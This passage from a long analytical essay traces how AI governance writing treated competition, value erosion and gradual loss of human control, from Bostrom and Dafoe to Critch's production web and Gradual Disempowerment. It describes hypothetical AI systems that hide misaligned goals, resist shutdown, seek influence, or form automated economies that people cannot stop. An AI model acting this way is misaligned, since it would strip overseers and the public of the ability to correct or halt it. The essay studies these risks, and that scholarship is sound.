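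Assadi looked more closely at farming. Farmers could get more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers, so their societies grew larger and tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases than the people they replaced. The writer Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi pointed out that it was not really a mistake, because nobody had been in a position to choose it for humanity. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands kept their way of life because farmers did not yet have ships that could reach them, which had the same effect as a strong defense.

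Agriculture is the best historical example of value erosion, because the new technology worked as its users intended and still left many of them worse off. It also shows that the result may not be permanent, since farming societies eventually produced modern wealth and medicine, though this took thousands of years. Assadi's term "evolutionary future" allows for this, because it means a future that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen, whether or not it turns out to be bad.

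Modern countries often do things that put them at a disadvantage. Assadi gives the example that many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and using more of it could make them more competitive. Old constitutions and religions also persist even though they aren't the most efficient arrangements available. If competition were as powerful as the two-owner example implies, it should already have removed many such practices.

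Assadi gave two reasons why this freedom may not last. First, people can make inefficient choices because most of them live well above subsistence, and they would have less room to choose if population growth ever caught up with economic growth. Second, technology has been changing so quickly that competition has had little time to remove uncompetitive practices. If progress eventually slowed, competition could act on the same practices for centuries. Both reasons are plausible, but the conditions they describe may be very far away. The recent record is therefore better evidence about the next few decades than about the long-run future that worried Bostrom.

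### Stopping the erosion

A tax can remove the disadvantage of having values. In the two-owner example, a tax of a tenth of the return on any owner who reinvests everything would slow the second owner's growth to 18%, and the shares would stay equal. Bostrom proposed a similar tax on uploads' outsourcing. He preferred it to a ban because uploads could still use rented modules where these were most productive. The revenue could subsidize minds that kept their capacity for enjoyment.

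One country can't solve the problem this way. If it slows its own economy to protect what it values, it becomes the first owner in the example, and a country without the tax becomes the second. Bostrom concluded that only a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could reliably control the process. This could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance or even a shared moral code with some means of enforcement. He argued that a singleton could be minimal and leave most people's lives alone. But any power strong enough to rule out competition everywhere could also become totalitarian, as Dafoe feared a world agency for AI might.

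Assadi considered two alternatives to world government: very strong cooperation among many powers, and the lasting advantage for defense that the patient owner needs. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of the three, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong cooperation, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

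Probabilities of 70%, 60% and 50%, for example, multiply to 21%. Assadi gave no such numbers, and wanted only to show that a person has to be very confident about at least one of the three to dismiss the possibility. The calculation doesn't measure how bad that future would be. Assadi thought it could fall drastically short of what was possible, because the best futures may be many times better than merely good ones, and what wins a competition is unlikely to closely match what is good.

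Cooperation has often grown out of competition. In *The Future of Darwinism*, Tomasik (2013) gave multicellular organisms and human societies as examples, and left open whether competition or deliberate government would shape the future. Technology might help governments bind themselves to agreements. Assadi mentioned a proposal for environmental treaties in which countries deposit large sums and lose them if they break their promises.

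But somebody has to detect the cheating, and technology can also help cheats. In 2015 a programming contest asked entrants to write inspection software for an imaginary disarmament treaty. The software had to look honest to expert reviewers but accept fake warheads as real. The winning program could be tricked into approving an object that contained very little nuclear material, so a country could have claimed credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

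Dafoe thought value erosion might be easier to manage than a sudden catastrophe because it is slow enough for people to observe it and coordinate. But he also saw that, with such a slow process, people may never reach a point where they feel they have to act. Assadi was more doubtful about the whole effort. The people most worried about value erosion tend to believe that competition shapes history more than decisions do, and if they are right, a decision to stop the erosion may not achieve much.

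## How far the agendas connected competition with loss of human control

Value erosion describes what people sacrifice to compete. People could also end up unable to decide anything important, but the early agendas were much less clear about that, partly because "loss of control" covers several different events. A harbor that automates its cranes can illustrate four of them.

- **Developers lose control of a misaligned system.** The software that runs the cranes pursues a goal its makers did not intend, and hides this or stops them from switching it off.
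- **Operators lose control to machine speed.** The software follows the harbor managers' instructions, but it acts so fast that they learn of a bad decision only from its consequences.
- **The public loses control to an elite.** The software obeys the harbor's owners perfectly. The dockworkers, who could once halt the country's trade by striking, have nothing left to withhold.
- **Humanity loses control to competition.** Every harbor's software obeys its owner. Any owner could take decisions back from it but would lose ships to other harbors, so none does. Eventually nobody can change where the industry is going, including the owners.

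Losing control to a misaligned system requires a fault in the AI, but losing it to an elite or to competition does not. If an elite takes control, some people still direct what happens, whereas nobody does if competition determines the outcome.

### Reading the two early texts

The table compares what Dafoe wrote in 2018 with what Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote in 2019.

| Who loses control, and to what | 2018 agenda | 2019 article | Shared assumption | Left out |
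|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, to a misaligned system | Advanced AI could outmaneuver human oversight, and racing makes this likelier | Competitive pressure leads engineers to accept unsafe behavior | Enough caution would keep the system under control | What competition does if everyone is cautious enough |
| Operators, to machine speed | Crises could escalate faster than people can manage | Armies may adopt fast weapons because their rivals do | The harm comes as a war or a crash | A lasting handover of decisions |
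| The public, to an elite | Surveillance and autonomous weapons could shift power to leaders | Monopoly, job losses and eroded privacy, in one sentence | Whoever gains power can use it as they wish | Competition among the elites themselves |
| Humanity, to competition | One sentence on value erosion | Nothing direct | People make the trade-offs themselves | AI systems taking over the choices |

Most of what Dafoe wrote about control concerns developers. He expected advanced systems to become good at persuasion and deception, and gave AI safety nine of the agenda's 53 pages. He treated competition as something that makes developers hurry. This suggests a simple reading of the agenda, in which racing matters because it produces unsafe systems, and the idea that competition could harm humanity through safe ones appears only in the sentence on value erosion.

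Several passages count against that reading. The abstract warns of a race that "sacrifices safety and other values", and the section on races includes transparency, accountability and democracy among those values. Dafoe also feared a tax-cutting race between countries, which could happen without any AI system misbehaving.

But Dafoe did little with these observations. Right after listing transparency, accountability and democracy, he turned to the worry that racing developers would be less cautious before deploying powerful systems. His next research questions are about how close races are, how a leader can keep its lead and how much risk racing adds, given some model of AI safety. None is about how a race might wear down accountability or democracy. The passage on taxes leads to a research question, but that question is about how to share out money. He didn't ask whether governments in such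 a race could still choose a different course.

The table of contents is the best evidence for the simple reading. The agenda has at least one dedicated section each on totalitarianism, great-power war and misaligned AI, but none on value erosion, the remaining catastrophic risk on its list. The part on ideal governance includes questions about what people value and where their values are heading, but not about which values would survive competition.

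The gap is weak evidence about what Dafoe believed. He warned readers that the document was far from comprehensive and that some of its sentences summarized a large body of thought, as the one on value erosion clearly does. But a newcomer reading the agenda in 2018 would have found a long list of questions about dangerous races and almost nothing to work on if the competitors' systems turned out to be safe.

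One passage comes close to the missing idea. Dafoe explained why aligning AI is hard by comparing it to aligning companies. Laws and regulators are meant to make the profit motive serve society, but they sometimes fail, as with Enron's accounts, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and Volkswagen's emissions tests. He pointed out that these scandals happened even though the companies were full of informed people with common sense, and the regulators were about as intelligent as the companies. A powerful AI might lack common sense and outwit the regulator.

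He meant this as an analogy for a single AI system, but it can also be read literally, as a question about what happens to companies when AI replaces the informed people inside them. A company whose managers and engineers had all been replaced would still pursue profit under the same laws, but it would have no employee who might refuse an order or call a journalist. Later writers built their scenarios on that possibility.

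Zwetsloot and Dafoe's concept of structural risk fits humanity's loss of control to competition very well. The harbor example passes their counterfactual test, because if one owner held back, ships would simply go elsewhere. But the decision-makers under pressure in their article are always people: a president in a nuclear crisis, an engineer at Uber, a general choosing weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not discuss the possibility that the pressure might lead people to stop being the decision-makers. That is understandable in a short article for national security readers, but the case they left out may be the most serious structural risk.

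### Three works of 2019 that came closer

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* appeared in January 2019, a month before the article, and came from the same Oxford institute. Dafoe had already cited a draft, though only as one of several ways to limit what an AI can do. Drexler described in detail the narrow AI services that Dafoe later used to explain the ecology perspective. A company developing a new drug could use separate services to design molecules, predict side effects and plan the trials, each of which would stop after finishing its bounded task.

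These systems are controllable, as Drexler intended. He argued that human oversight need not slow automated research much, because people could set the aims and check the results without approving every step. He also thought that a world well supplied with such services could restrain a misaligned superintelligent agent. His chapter on the risks of the services themselves covers help for people who want to do harm, the building of dangerous agents, and products that are seductive but bad for their users.

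Drexler's picture of AI services answers much of the worry about misaligned systems and some of the worry about speed, but far less of the worry about workers, such as the dockworkers, being replaced. If AI services can do every task in the economy, their owners don't need anyone's labor, and each owner competes with others who also have excellent services. If AI can be both very capable and controllable, the question of competition becomes more pressing, because companies lose the most obvious reason to hesitate before automating everything.

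In March 2019, Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* described a disaster without a sudden takeover. In its first half, AI makes people much better at achieving what they can measure, but what they really want is often hard to measure. A police force can train a system to reduce reported crime, and the system may discourage victims from reporting if that lowers the figure more than preventing crime does. People notice some of these failures and correct the measures. But as companies and governments rely on systems that pursue the wrong targets, human reasoning gradually loses its ability to compete with them, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

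The essay's second half is about AI systems that seek influence because training happened to favor systems that do. They behave well as long as it serves them, and many fail together during a war or some other crisis.

The systems in the second half of the essay are not controllable. Those in the first half are harder to classify, because their operators can adjust or replace each one, at least early on, but the systems don't do what the operators really want. Christiano said he was describing the main problems he expected if nobody solved the alignment problem. So the essay explains how humanity could lose control gradually, with many systems involved and no single cause, but it leaves open whether this could happen if the systems were obedient.

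Jesse Clifton's research agenda on cooperation and conflict, which the Effective Altruism Foundation published in December 2019, does cover obedient systems. Clifton worried about failures of cooperation among powerful actors, such as wars, extortion and arms races, which he noted could happen among people who merely use narrow but powerful AI tools. He cited Dafoe's 2018 agenda and said their interests overlapped, which makes Clifton's agenda the most direct continuation of Dafoe's among the three.

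One of Clifton's examples shows both the promise and the difficulty of using AI to avoid war. Two countries, A and B, want a territory worth 10 to each. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 2, so A can expect 4 from a war and B can expect 2. If both trusted a simulator to estimate the odds, they could instead settle the matter by a random draw that gave A a 60% chance of getting the territory. The draw would be worth 6 to A and 4 to B, which is 2 more than war for each. But if A lost the draw, it could still expect 4 from a war, so the commitment problem remains.

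Dafoe had hoped that AI might help with this by making commitments that nobody could break. Clifton also saw a danger in such commitments. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window, since the other then has to swerve. If both do it at once, they crash. A government could similarly give an AI system an order, impossible to cancel, to retaliate unless a rival gives in, and it would want to do this before the rival did.

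The owner of a controllable AI system can deliberately give up control of it, because being unable to back down is an advantage against rivals. Competition can therefore lead to loss of control even without misalignment. Clifton mostly feared the damage that conflict would do, though, and his agenda barely covers how people might lose influence in a peaceful economy.

### What people lose when machines trade with one another

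*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) is a report for AI researchers that lists 29 directions for technical work. It starts from the observation that most safety research concerns one person giving instructions to one AI system. Critch and Krueger expected this simple situation not to last. Once a single owner could safely delegate to a powerful system, others would want a share in controlling it, its makers would want to sell copies, and rivals would want to reproduce it. Many people would then be delegating to many systems, a situation nobody had planned for.

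Critch and Krueger then described how economic displacement could endanger human survival. Companies without any people might first appear in finance, supply chains or manufacturing, perhaps because idealistic founders want them to be transparent. Others might take up mining, drilling and forestry, and supply the first group with raw materials. If these companies could together sustain and expand an economy with no human participants, people would lose what Critch and Krueger called "trade leverage".

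Suppose a mining company sells 80% of its ore to factories that make things for people. If everyone boycotted those factories, the company would lose 80% of its revenue and would have to listen. Twenty years later, it may be selling 95% of its ore to automated companies that build data centers, power plants and mining machines, mostly for one another. The same boycott would then cost it only 5% of its revenue, even though nobody has taken anything from the boycotters and they may well be richer than before.

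The danger to human survival comes from the side effects of an economy that no longer depends on people. People need a narrow range of temperatures, breathable air, clean water and complex food, while machines already work under the sea and on Mars, so such an economy has no commercial reason to keep the Earth habitable for people. Critch and Krueger thought it would be hazardous to people unless the leading companies arranged something like welfare payments and environmental protection, for reasons other than what people could offer in return.

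They illustrated how companies might reach that point with a small business owner named Alice, who writes a blog to attract customers. She falls behind when her competitors hire specialists in search rankings, so she lets a specialist firm design the layout, then choose the headlines, and finally write the posts. She makes each of these decisions herself, and by the end she has no part in the blog.

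A machine could push someone out in the same way by being faster or making better decisions. Critch and Krueger added the less obvious reason that a computer can produce a record of how it reached a decision, while no one can inspect a person's thinking. In business that depends on trust, companies might prefer to deal with machines because their decisions are easier to verify, even when a person would do the job just as well.

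The scenario is weakest on ownership. People own today's companies, directly or through pension funds, and can demand dividends no matter how little the companies need workers or customers. If the mining company's shareholders still receive its profits, they keep both an income and a vote. Control then passes to an elite, which is bad for everyone else, but some people still control the machine economy. For humanity as a whole to lose control, owners would also have to lose their power over companies. Competition could bring this about if companies that pay dividends or wait for shareholders' approval grow more slowly than companies that do neither. Critch and Krueger assumed that autonomous companies would outcompete human institutions, but did not show how large that advantage would be.

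Their report's definition of *prepotent* AI also separates two stages that other writers tend to treat as one. AI is prepotent if it would change the world at least as much as humanity has and if no group of people could stop it, even if they all suddenly agreed to. The machine economy in their scenario eventually meets this definition, but for years before that, people could stop it if they agreed to, and they don't agree.

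Critch and Krueger noted that humanity might go extinct despite being able to prevent it "at every point along the way". They said this possibility might be very important but did not pursue it. In such a case, competition alone would cause the loss of control, because every system would stay controllable to the end and people would fail only to agree.

### When every part of the economy works

Critch gave a more detailed account in a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes*. In his main scenario, companies automate management, then the rest of their work, and begin to trade mostly with other automated companies, forming a network he called the "production web". The network makes people richer at first, but becomes harder and harder for them to understand. By the time they are sure that the companies are not preserving what humans need to live,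 the companies supply so many basic needs and protect their facilities so well that nobody can shut them down.

He told the story again with engineering automated before management, and it ended the same way. The retelling illustrated a "robust agent-agnostic process", which leads to much the same outcome whichever agents carry it out and in whatever order. If one company's board keeps its human managers on principle, another company takes its customers. The idea is very close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's counterfactual test, applied to an entire economy instead of a crisis or a car crash.

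Researchers dispute whether the systems in the production web are controllable. Christiano objected in the comments that an AI which really worked for a company's shareholders would not help to kill them, so the story seemed to contain ordinary misalignment as well. He also thought that a rich machine economy could look after people with a very small share of its resources. Critch agreed that the share would be tiny in the long run, but he thought the trouble would come early, when companies that ignored human values could quickly outgrow the others before anyone had made an agreement to prevent it.

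This resembles the earlier disagreement over value erosion, in which patient owners can postpone pursuing what they care about. It also depends on how much faster a company grows if it disregards people, which nobody has measured. Laws and customers could easily offset a 1% advantage, but with a 50% advantage the company might grow too fast for them to respond.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Krueger and four co-authors, extended the argument beyond companies. It starts from the claim that large institutions serve people partly because they need them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Culture needs people too, because until recently ideas could spread only through human minds, which limited the reach of ideas that ruined their followers. AI can take over the human role in all three, which would remove the need for people.

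Dafoe had already made parts of this argument about workers and soldiers, but in his version the chain ends with powerful people in charge.

*Gradual Disempowerment* mainly adds that losing human control in one area makes it harder to resist losing it in others. Suppose automation puts a country's truck drivers out of work. They demand a tax on the freight companies, which spend part of their new profits lobbying against it. The government now depends on those companies for revenue and gives way. Meanwhile the drivers get their news and much of their companionship from AI systems that the same industry pays for, and fewer of them turn up to the next protest. In a healthy society these institutions can correct each other, as when voters restrain companies or journalists expose officials, but here they are all moving away from human control.

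In this account, control could pass from the public to an elite and then from the elite to nobody. The elite could lose control because a minister or chief executive who relies on AI for every decision, and would lose office or market share by ignoring it, has little more freedom than the truck driver. None of this requires a hostile AI, a single breakthrough or an elite that wins.

The claim about need is plausible but incomplete. The nearest existing comparison is states that live on oil money, which many political scientists think helps rulers ignore their citizens. Norway has a great deal of oil, yet it is one of the most democratic countries in the world. It had working democratic institutions before it found the oil, which suggests that institutions can outlast the need that helped create them. But Norway still needs its people to run hospitals, pay taxes and serve in the army, and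 there is no example of a society that doesn't need its people at all.

The early governance texts had little visible influence on this later work. Critch and Krueger cited neither the 2018 agenda nor the 2019 article, although they thanked Dafoe for comments. They credited the idea of a machine economy that people cannot stop to a 1951 lecture by Alan Turing. In 2023, Critch cited Zwetsloot and Dafoe in the classification of risks he wrote with Stuart Russell. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes itself as a generalization of earlier work on particular social systems and names Korinek and Stiglitz, the economists whose paper on machine labor Dafoe had also used. The two lines of work share some people and at least one important source, but the later one seems to have grown mostly out of debates about AI alignment.

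### Would people with obedient AI let it happen?

All these scenarios face an obvious objection. If AI systems do what their owners want, and almost nobody wants humanity to lose control, people will ask their systems to help prevent it. They will have better forecasts than any earlier generation had, and advice whenever they need it. The process is also slow enough for people to notice. It seems unlikely that billions of well-advised people would do nothing for decades, as these scenarios require.

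Critch and Krueger presented an "optimistic view" based on past cases in which people coordinated on technology without much technical preparation. Scientists discovered in 1973 that certain chemicals damage the ozone layer, and by 1987 governments had signed the Montreal Protocol to phase them out. The engineers who maintain the internet's basic protocols have no formal hierarchy and decide by "rough consensus and running code".

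AI could make such cooperation easier. Dafoe wanted researchers to study AI systems that mediate disputes, find deals between strangers and monitor compliance without exposing secrets. He also thought the possible gains from advanced AI were so large that it would be foolish to risk them by squabbling over shares, and people who came to share this view would have a strong reason to agree.

Advice that is good for each person can be bad for all of them if everyone follows it. Suppose a company's directors ask an honest, obedient AI whether to replace their human managers. It may correctly answer that automation on this scale is dangerous if everyone does it, that everyone else is doing it, and that the company will be bankrupt in three years if it holds out. The directors understand the danger and automate anyway, as in any collective action problem. To change that, AI has to help the parties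 make agreements they can check and enforce, which is a much more specific hope than that it will keep people well informed.

The ozone case was also easier. A small number of companies made the chemicals, substitutes were within reach, and a country that complied did not fall behind in every industry at once. A limit on replacing people would affect almost every employer and army, and those that cheated would gain the most. Internet protocols are an even weaker comparison, since everyone benefits from using the same ones and nobody gains by defecting.

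Time may also be short. The Montreal Protocol took 14 years from discovery to signature. If people's bargaining power halved every five years as machines replaced them, a movement that took that long to reach an agreement would have about 14% of its original leverage left. The halving time is invented, but the problem doesn't depend on it. People have to act while they are still needed, which is also when the economy is booming and the danger looks most speculative.

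Even if people agreed to take back control, Critch and Krueger pointed out that shutting down many systems at once can be dangerous, even when each has a safe off switch. A hospital copes when one doctor is ill, but not when all its doctors stay home on the same day. Stopping only some of the systems is worse than stopping all of them if those left running depend on the rest, as when pilots keep taking off during an air traffic controllers' strike. A society that waits too long could therefore be able to safely switch off any one system but not the economy the systems run.

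Critch and Krueger cited the flash crash and the First World War as evidence that people might fail. In the war, commanders met machine guns and poison gas with outdated tactics. Critch and Krueger also asked readers to imagine that, in ten years, half of all people could think a thousand times faster than today. Science and diplomacy might flourish, but pollution might also build up before anyone had written rules for it, and the sudden upheaval might tempt many groups to grab power.

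None of this shows that coordination will fail, and Critch and Krueger declined to predict whether it would. They argued that it would be wise to work out technical solutions before an unstable period begins. One proposal was to design powerful systems that several companies or governments can direct jointly. A state that shares control of the leading system has less reason to race to build its own.

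They also proposed looking for "human-compatible equilibria", meaning roles in which nobody gains by replacing a person with a machine. Their simplest example was a game that pays a reward only to players who prove they are human. They called it trivial and asked whether there were any others. Voting and jury service both work this way, since nobody holds these roles by being better at them than a computer. If people keep such roles, and the roles keep real power, people have leverage that doesn't depend on being useful. The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* is a reason to doubt that the roles will keep real power, because votes matter less if the government doesn't need voters' cooperation between elections.

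Events in 2026 offer some support to both sides. That September, the heads of several leading AI companies endorsed a slower pace within hours of one another, showing that fierce rivals can publicly acknowledge a shared danger. However, they were worried mainly about unsafe systems and left the binding rules to governments. The companies that stand to gain by replacing their staff with AI that works have made no comparable statement.

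*Gradual Disempowerment* also treats the outcome as open. It calls for research and data collection, international coordination and comprehensive regulation to moderate the growth of AI's influence and strengthen people's influence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws a related conclusion from a flowchart of how the loss of control might happen. In it, capable AI comes into wide use, displaces people from work and leaves them unable to afford basic needs. No single system or event causes this, so much of the prevention has to happen after the AI exists, by managing how society adopts it and making sure people's needs are met. Most of this work falls to governments, which are losing their reasons to do it, according to *Gradual Disempowerment*.

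*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a newer criticism, questions whether the process would run smoothly enough to reach its end. It finds that *Gradual Disempowerment* and a related account by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh both assume uninterrupted technological progress while people lose power. This is a strong assumption, because AI development depends on investors, customers, power grids, chip factories and political calm. Mass unemployment could damage all of these long before machines could maintain them without human help.

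An interruption might give people time to reorganize while they were still needed, which would support the objection. But it might also be a collapse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes how accumulating disruptions can weaken a society until one critical event causes a catastrophe. People in that society would lose control without being displaced by a stable machine economy.
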